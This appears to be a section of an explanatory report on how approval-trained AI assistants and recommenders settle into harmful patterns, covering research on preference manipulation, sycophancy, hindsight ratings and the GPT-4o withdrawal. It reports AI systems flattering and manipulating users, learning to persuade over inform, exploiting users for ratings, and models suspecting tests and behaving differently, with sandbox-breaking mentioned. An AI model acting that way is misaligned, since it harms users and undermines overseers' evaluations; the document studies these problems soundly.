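The assistant that gradually stops teaching its users has a similar problem. The starting point scored higher than the endpoint on the developer's own objective, so a wrong objective cannot explain the decline.

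### When the system changes what users want

A system that predicts what people will click can improve by making better predictions or by making people easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system makes people easier to predict. The system has an incentive to change users whenever doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the learning method doesn't lead the system to act on it, for example because the method optimizes only for immediate results.

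In one experiment, an agent played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by one point in the next. The agent's training counted only the current reward, so it should never have cooperated. Agents trained with simple learning methods mostly behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, although the reward had not changed, because selection favoured copies whose earlier cooperation had raised their later rewards.

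In a simulated news service, recommenders with population-based training also changed their users more than those without it. Users' interests shifted faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations changed users, and the audience shifted without population-based training too, so the finding concerns only the difference between the methods. Rotating learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit later from its own earlier actions, largely fixed the problem in the small tests but did not work well in the news service.

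A company adds a similar layer of selection if it trains an assistant on single replies and then releases whichever version brings more users back. The choice of releases could therefore reveal an incentive to change users that was hidden in training. However, Krueger and colleagues did not study release decisions.

If a system changes what users want, someone has to decide which of their wants the correct objective should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard this is. In its main example, an assistant can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially wants never to see them. If he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who always wants more, and if the assistant then leaves him alone, he returns to his original views. No behaviour is best by the standards of both versions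 of Bob, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

Let θ stand for the state of mind from which a user judges an event. An objective then has the form

total reward = sum over all steps of R_θ(what happens at that step)

and the difficulty lies in choosing θ. Suppose each step counts as Bob judges it at the time. The original Bob rates the first conspiracy theory at −100, but the changed Bob rates every later one at +100. The running total is −100, then 0, then +100, so from the third step onwards it pays to change him. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for users with two possible states of mind and a change that cannot be undone. If the changed user would be more satisfied in the long run than the original user could ever be, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

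They compare eight objectives, and each has a serious weakness.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Rewards making users easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end, applied to everything that happened | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in early wishes and make the later user miserable |
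| Natural shifts | The user's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping users improve their preferences, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The user's about the next step only | Limits what the system can do, and still rewards quick manipulation |
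| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still reward changing the user |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the user | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. With final reward, the system has an incentive to change Bob even if there is only one step, because the changed Bob approves of what happened.

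Rewarding an assistant according to the user's initial judgement does not remove its incentive to change the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there. Initial reward can also preserve a bad starting point. If a therapy chatbot learns what a patient wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, it may go on encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them. Periodically training a new reward model may not help, because a user whose preferences the system has locked in may keep asking for the same thing.

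Short planning horizons are another imperfect remedy. Krueger and colleagues favour keeping systems focused on immediate results, which rules out manipulation that takes many steps. But clickbait works in a single step, and the loss of trust it causes appears only later. A longer horizon would include that loss, but would also allow slower kinds of manipulation.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows influence only if every version of the user is at least as well off as they would be without the system. Among the behaviours that meet this condition, it selects one where no alternative would make one version better off without making another worse off. For Bob, the only behaviour that meets the condition is leaving him alone.

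The repair test therefore gives two answers for Bob. If the developer corrects the objective to match what Bob originally wanted, the assistant stops showing him conspiracy theories, he returns to his old views and the pattern disappears. If the developer uses the changed Bob's standards instead, nothing needs correcting. Most people would side with the original Bob, but the mathematics doesn't determine whose standards to use. If the assistant had persuaded someone who hated exercise to love it, the numbers could be the same and many people would side with the changed person.

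These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. They also assume the developer knows exactly what every version of the user wants, which makes the problem easier than it is in practice. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Is it all misspecification?

All the harmful patterns might still result from objectives that leave something out. An objective that rewards flattery leaves out accuracy. The threshold provider's objective leaves out what users gain, and an objective that rewards changing Bob leaves out how he came to want what he wants. An objective that covered users' long-run welfare, including the system's own influence on them, would rank all these outcomes low. Krueger and colleagues themselves describe the exploitation of changes in users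 as a specification problem.

Economists have a similar ideal in the complete contract, which specifies what to do in every possible situation and would align a worker's incentives perfectly with the employer's goal. Real contracts are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to an employment contract. On this view, a degraded equilibrium is another consequence of an incomplete contract, and retraining loops affect only how quickly the consequences arrive and how long they last.

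The clarifying question example shows that a harmful pattern can persist without a misspecified goal. Even if the objective covered everything users care about, and so ranked asking the question above answering immediately, the greedy learner would still answer immediately because it has wrongly concluded from one trial that asking cannot lead to the better outcome. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) draws the same distinction for delegation in general, treating conflicting objectives and unequal information as separate sources of trouble between the person who delegates a task and the one who carries it out.

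Greedy learning could be counted as part of the specification, but "misspecification" would then no longer help a developer decide whether to change the reward or collect different data, and these repairs are not interchangeable. The case for counting it is that a developer who cares about long-run welfare should also value experiments that lead to better service later, and a greedy learner ignores their value. Krueger and colleagues offer some support for this view. They call performance metrics incomplete specifications and argue that the choice of algorithm helps to specify the means a system may use. But if "specification" covers the algorithm, the data and the starting model as well as the objective, it covers almost every way in which training can go wrong. In the game against the agent's own past moves, the reward stayed the same, and only the learning method made the difference.

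The misspecification view is partly right. Calling an equilibrium degraded implies a standard by which another state is better, so the equilibrium always scores low on some objective. A wrong objective also explains the direction of the best-documented harms, including the flattery of the April 2025 GPT-4o update. The clarifying question, by contrast, is a theoretical example. Nobody has shown that a deployed assistant with a correct objective is stuck in a worse pattern, and this would be hard to show because companies rarely have a measure of benefit that they trust. A developer who finds a harmful pattern should therefore suspect the objective first, but should not assume that correcting it will be enough.

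The misspecification view also does not require anyone to write a complete objective in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can do well with incomplete objectives if she keeps revising them. Suppose the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast she can react. An objective that covers the attributes she currently cares about most then improves her situation for a while, until she has to choose a new one. If the system also leaves the omitted attributes untouched, repeated revisions can lead to the best possible state. In their recommender example, each objective would need to cover only two attributes.

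Revising the objective is a remedy only if the person revising it has stable preferences and can see the true state of the world. A user in a delusional spiral meets neither condition, and neither does an evaluator who cannot tell that an answer is wrong. If such people revised the objective, they could entrench the pattern. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the system must not interfere with the person's ability to change its objective. An assistant can interfere by changing the person's judgement, even if she still has the means to change the objective.

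### Slow failure through measured goals

*What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, is an early account of how such problems could spread through a whole society. He argues that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, and does less for goals that they cannot. He distinguishes persuading people from helping them work out what is true, and raising their reported life satisfaction from helping them live well. An assistant that learns by trial and error from approval gets steadily better at persuading people and raising their reported satisfaction.

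Christiano expects people to manage this for a while by noticing problems, improving their measures and restricting manipulation. As the world becomes more complex, that work also becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand it to systems that learn by trial and error from other measurable goals. Eventually, the combined effect of millions of systems pursuing simple objectives works against attempts at large-scale repair. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

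In the comments under the post, Christiano describes this scenario as one in which "our only problem is specifying goals". But he also claims that people gradually lose the ability to correct the goals, which would make the problem persist in a way that misspecification alone doesn't. In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman disputed this claim, arguing that such in-between states are unstable. He argued that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it to build better-aligned AI and undo things like the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook. If they have lost the power to undo such things, he expects them to go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

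Later experiments have settled part of this. Wen and colleagues found that training can make a model better at persuading people without making it much better at informing them. Real evaluators approved of more of its answers after training, although hardly more of them were correct. Williams and colleagues showed that chatbots trained on simulated ratings can learn to exploit particular users. In one of their environments, advice on harmful actions raised users' later ratings, which created a small version of the incentive that Krueger and colleagues described. Carroll's question about whose preferences should count remains unsettled. The theorems of Wei and colleagues make it more pressing, because users in their model end up fully approving of whichever type of output takes over.

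The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update within days fits both Shulman's view that people reverse such failures while they still can and the early part of Christiano's scenario, in which people still notice and fix problems. It therefore isn't evidence for one view over the other. Shulman and Christiano disagree about a later stage, which no experiment has tested, when the people and systems responsible for corrections have come to depend on measured approval.

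## Detecting a degraded equilibrium and getting out of it

The figures a company collects most easily, such as average ratings and return rates, measure approval, which holds steady and may be high in a degraded equilibrium. These figures cover only people who still use the product, reflect how they feel soon after an answer, and leave out answers the assistant no longer gives. They can show that users are less happy than they were last month, but not that users would be better off with a different assistant.

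### Comparing ratings with later outcomes

An experiment with a shopping chatbot shows how much a dashboard can miss. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small public model, one on ratings given at the end of the conversation and the other on ratings that took the outcome of the purchase into account. They then gave each of 200 people a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and let them question one version before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the chatbot straight away. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

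The team also scored how well each person had done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product available, divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
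| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People who used the first version would have done better on average by buying nothing, yet their immediate ratings were as good as the other group's. Given how much scores varied between people, a developer would need only about 25 participants per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference in benefit. The developer would need about 6,000 per group to detect a real difference of 0.05 in immediate ratings, and the result would favour the worse chatbot.

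Among people who used the second version, higher immediate ratings were correlated with greater benefit. The team found no significant correlation for the first version. Immediate ratings may therefore be a reasonable guide to a model's benefit unless the model was trained to raise them.

The shop was simulated and the chatbot's replies were written in advance, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real products. A shopping requirement is also unusually easy to check. For advice about a marriage or a career, a company would have to ask people weeks later how things turned out. Those who had stopped using the assistant would be the hardest to reach and perhaps the most important. The company would also need a comparison group using a different version of the assistant, because a poor outcome may reflect a hard problem rather than bad advice.

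### Disturbing the system

A pattern can produce poor outcomes without being stable. To test for stability, a developer can change the assistant's behaviour, leave the reward and the data collection alone, and let normal training continue. In the repair test for misspecification, the developer instead corrects the reward and leaves the behaviour alone.

Suppose 60% of an assistant's answers to personal questions flatter the user, and the share has been steady for months. The developer trains a copy until the share falls to 50%, then resumes the usual training on that copy. If the share rises to 53%, 55% and 57% over the next three rounds, each round is closing about 30% of the remaining gap to 60%, and the pattern is stable. If the share stays at 50%, the usual training isn't returning it to 60%. If it keeps falling, the copy has moved into another basin of attraction, and the developer has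 unintentionally found a way out of the original pattern.

An undisturbed copy should run alongside the disturbed one, since a change in the user base could move both. The test may also have to run for many rounds. If each round closed only 5% of the gap, it would take 14 rounds to close half of it, and a developer who stopped after three might wrongly conclude that the pattern had gone.

Users' habits need a separate test, because they can be stable even if the model's behaviour is not. A company could give some users a less flattering assistant for several weeks, then offer them both versions and see which they choose and how they use it. Testing less flattery is easier to justify than testing more, but it cannot show how close the present state is to a worse one.

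### Estimating the strength of feedback

A developer who keeps records of retraining may be able to estimate how strongly the system reinforces itself without disturbing it. Hardt shows that two successive changes in a model's forecasts are enough to find the feedback coefficient c:

c = (1 + δ) × second change / first change

δ is the strength of the penalty on large forecasts. Suppose the forecast for flattering answers rises by 0.60 in one round of retraining and by 0.42 in the next. With no penalty, δ is zero and c = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.7. If the developer had been using a penalty of δ = 0.45, the same changes would give c = 1.015. Because this is above 1, the forecasts would never settle without the penalty.

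The developer can also calculate where retraining will settle. For the flattering answers in the earlier example, the forecast started at zero, so the first change is s, the part of approval that does not depend on the model. The fixed point is s / (1 − c) = 0.60 / 0.30 = 2.0. For candid answers, changes of 1.00 and 0.20 give c = 0.2 and a fixed point of 1.25. Candid answers are still ahead after two rounds, but the developer can already tell that flattery will overtake them.

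This works only if the developer treats the two types of answer separately. Hardt's formula for a model with a single c pools all the changes, and here it would give a c of about 0.33. The fixed points would then be about 1.5 for candid answers and 0.9 for flattering ones, and the developer would get no warning.

The method also assumes that average approval rises in a straight line with the forecast, or that its log-odds do if the feedback is a yes-or-no click. Each type of answer must keep appearing, since an answer that nobody receives gets no ratings. Above all, s and c must stay the same from one round to the next. Hardt notes that if either drifts, the ratio no longer isolates the feedback. For example, if there were no feedback, but new customers who like flattery raised s from 0.60 to 1.02, the forecasts would go through the same values and the formula would still give 0.7.

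His result assumes unlimited data, but real samples add noise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and each round uses 100 of them, the estimate of 0.7 for c has a standard error of about 0.24, too large to tell whether c is below 1. With 10,000 ratings per round, the standard error falls to 0.024. The estimate is best in the early rounds, while the forecasts are still changing. By the tenth round the change is only 0.02, and at the fixed point the developer can't estimate c without disturbing the system.

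A high c is not evidence of harm, because feedback can also be strong when the answers are good. For example, people may come to value good explanations more as they get used to them. Developers can use the estimate to identify which types of answer reinforce themselves, and should check those first for poor outcomes.

### What developers test before release

AI companies publish safety test results for new models in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 in tests covering usage policy, user wellbeing, mental health, and bias and integrity. Anthropic had earlier found Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the results as mixed compared with Mythos 5. The user wellbeing tests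 measure how the model handles requests that touch on the subject, not how users fare afterwards. Anthropic also investigated sycophancy in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025).

Comparing each model with its predecessor can miss a slow drift. If every release flattered users one percentage point more than the last, and the test had a margin of error of two points, ten releases could each pass as comparable to the one before while flattery rose by ten points. Comparing every release with a fixed baseline would show the rise, but not whether the baseline model already flattered users too much.

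In *GPT 5.5*, a review of the model card for an OpenAI model that is no longer the company's newest, the AI blogger thezvi found no improvement in the model's results on mental health, emotional resilience or self-harm. He also objected that these tests check whether a reply breaks OpenAI's policy, not whether it helps the user. OpenAI also tests for false statements using real conversations that users have flagged, but these leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, the kind that approval training can encourage.

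Developers do not publish some of their test results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi compared two model cards from November 2025 and complained that Google had described tests of Gemini 3 Pro without giving the results. He found several such gaps in Anthropic's card too, although it was 150 pages long.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use and outside testers. A sycophancy test would be of little use on a model that flattered people less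 when it suspected a test, though this finding is not evidence that these models do so.

Companies can't use tests before release to track the people who will later use the model. To do that, they would need to run longer versions of studies like the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, and repeat them with each major version of the model.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

A company can penalize agreement, use a judge to filter training conversations, roll back the model, or keep adding outside reference data. These measures all act on the model or its training data, and none requires the company to learn how its users fared. The company can also change what it asks users and when.

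Liang and colleagues propose asking after the outcome. Their argument turns on what a rating measures:

immediate rating ≈ expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight rating ≈ expected benefit, given what happens afterwards

A chatbot can raise a customer's immediate rating by telling her that a 4K television has 8K resolution, because she doesn't yet know the claim is false. Once she has bought the television and seen the picture, the lie lowers her rating.

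Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and letting people make bad purchases for the sake of training would be hard to defend, so the team had a language model simulate the consequences. In training, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a second step generates the outcome, and a simulated judge rates the conversation only after that. The simulation is not given what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot cannot get a higher rating by skewing the simulated outcome with false claims. The simulated outcomes may still be wrong, and these errors can teach the chatbot to give bad advice, such as advice biased against a brand that the simulation wrongly treats as unreliable.

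The team tried this in simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, with about 11,000 comparisons for each. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true benefit, while training on hindsight ratings raised both. The effects also spread beyond the training task. On a sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 68.5%, the version trained on immediate ratings for shopping scored 70.0%, and the hindsight version scored 66.7%. These differences are small, so a developer who relied on the sycophancy test would hardly have noticed that training on immediate ratings left real shoppers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

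In the experiment with people, hindsight training barely reduced immediate approval. The reduction may be larger for personal advice, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred affirming replies. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some consequences unfold over many stages and would need more elaborate simulations.

Later ratings also depend on the user's judgment. They correct mistakes that users discover, such as buying the wrong television, but a user whom the assistant has persuaded of a delusion may be just as pleased a month later. Hindsight ratings come close to what Carroll and colleagues call final reward, in which the changed user judges everything that happened.

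### Asking people what they want to see

Social media companies face a similar choice of signal. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares two such signals on Twitter, now called X. The researchers recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

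Twitter's own A/B tests had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed did. Participants also liked the ranking's choices slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its choices of political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the political tweets it chose expressed much more anger. A company that looked only at time spent or average satisfaction would have found no problem.

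The team then simulated a different ranking by picking the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 that person had judged. This selection contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility between political groups than the engagement ranking.

Most of the political improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards their own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues warn that ranking by stated preferences could therefore reinforce what people already believe. In their simulation, they avoided much of this problem with a small addition to the objective, which broke ties in favour of tweets without partisan hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

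The study did not change anyone's actual feed. The selection drew on only 20 tweets, about half of them picked for engagement, so it could include few civil tweets from the other side if the pool had few. The study also covers a single moment. Over time, a ranking changes what people post and whom they follow, and the team says that only further experiments can show how the effects develop through these feedback loops.

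For an assistant, this remedy applies mainly to signals such as return visits and length of use. A user who gives a thumbs-up is already saying what they like, and people who enjoy being agreed with will say so. Asking them more carefully may produce a clearer record of the same preference.

### Training for well-being, and the charge of paternalism

Anderson and colleagues want to go further and train assistants for people's long-term well-being. They call on providers to offer at least one widely available well-being mode that users can choose, while the ordinary mode would still serve tasks such as coding and summarising. Users would also pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

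Their example is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Over several weeks it can put off an honest look at the situation, and no rating of a single reply will penalise it. They describe three kinds of signal that could:

- The cheapest scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping a person to live with uncertainty or to see another point of view. Researchers would first have to check that these scores predict outcomes that matter.
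- A second model can learn to predict from an unfinished conversation how it will turn out, and training can then reward each reply for the change in that prediction. If the prediction goes from 0.4 to 0.7 after a comforting reply and ends at 0.3, the rewards are +0.3 and −0.4, so temporary comfort gains nothing overall.
- The most expensive compares whole conversations by their results, such as less regret or greater clarity, and requires follow-ups days or weeks later.

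Anderson and colleagues did not train such a model, so the proposal remains untested. They suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them.

One objection is that a company would be deciding what is good for people. Views of a good life differ, and a user who asks for support and is challenged instead may reasonably feel that the assistant has overstepped. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, could leave it or overrule the assistant at any time, and would get a short explanation whenever it disagreed with them. They concede that some paternalism would remain, because defaults and labels also steer people, and they want outsiders to audit how those are chosen.

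Their answer deals well with coercion. It also helps that the ordinary mode isn't neutral, since a company that trains on approval has already chosen to prioritize momentary satisfaction. But making the mode voluntary weakens it as a way out of a bad equilibrium, especially for the users who most need it. People who have come to rely on constant agreement are probably among the least likely to switch to a coach, and the most likely to switch back after the first unwelcome reply.

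Measuring outcomes also intrudes on users' privacy. To learn whether advice about a marriage helped, a provider has to ask about the marriage. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting as little data as possible, and only from volunteers. But volunteers may differ from other users, so a model trained on their outcomes could serve everyone else less well.

### Trying answers that current ratings disfavour

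If an assistant has stopped giving a certain kind of answer, better ratings or later outcomes can't reveal the value of such answers, because there are none to evaluate. Someone has to have the assistant give them deliberately to find out how good they are.

Testing an abandoned behavior can take few trials and dissatisfy few users. For example, an assistant may have stopped asking a clarifying question that would please 80% of users, while an immediate answer pleases 60%. Asking the question in 200 trials would give an approval estimate of 80%, plus or minus about six percentage points, which is enough to show that users prefer it. If the developer's low opinion of the question had been right and only half of users liked it, the trials would have left about 20 more people dissatisfied than immediate answers would have.

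Trials are much harder to run when users need time to adapt, because the company has to keep the same people on the new version for long enough and accept poor results in the meantime. Once the assistant in the earlier example has stopped teaching, users have no interest in being taught, so a trial with an effort of 2 scores −2, which is just the penalty for effort. A company running an ordinary A/B test would reject the change. If the same users keep the teaching assistant until their interest recovers to 1.5, the score rises to +1, which is better than the zero where the system had settled.

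If the company compares a candid assistant with a flattering one by immediate ratings alone, the flattering one may score higher again, so it should measure outcomes as well. People who receive an answer the company expects to be worse have a good claim to know that they are in an experiment.

### When users want the old model back

Users may resist a change even if a company has good reasons for it. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users protested, and some wrote as if they were grieving. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

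On one reading, GPT-4o was hard to withdraw because it had made users attached to it. OpenAI had trained and selected it partly for users' approval, and users had grown used to its warmth, much as people in Wei and colleagues' model come to prefer what they are shown. The protest would then be a result of the equilibrium and would not be evidence that GPT-4o had been good for them.

On the other reading, people lost something valuable. A person might have built a writing routine around the model, or found it comforting when they had little other company. Warmth is not the same as flattery, and OpenAI had already withdrawn the especially sycophantic update in April. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when the assistant was too affirming and again when it turned cold. The researchers blame the lack of choice between roles, which would make both complaints reasonable.

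The two readings are compatible. An attachment that a product has encouraged can still be painful to lose, much as the switching cost in the threshold model is real even if the provider created it. Both readings predict the protest, so the protest alone can't show how much of each was present. If, some months later, people who lost GPT-4o slept better, saw more of their friends or got more work done than similar people who kept it, that would support the first reading. If they did worse and had found no substitute, that would support the second. A fair comparison would need random assignment, because the subscribers who went back to GPT-4o had chosen to.

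The old behaviour came back because the company reversed its decision under pressure from customers, not because of training, so the episode looks only a little like a disturbance followed by a return. A second withdrawal lasted. The launch also changed much more than the assistant's warmth, so it is hard to say what people were objecting to.

A company that wants to leave such a pattern can give notice, keep the old model available for a while, and help people move their notes and routines to the new one. This makes the change easier for people the old model served well, but it also gives people it was harming more time with it.
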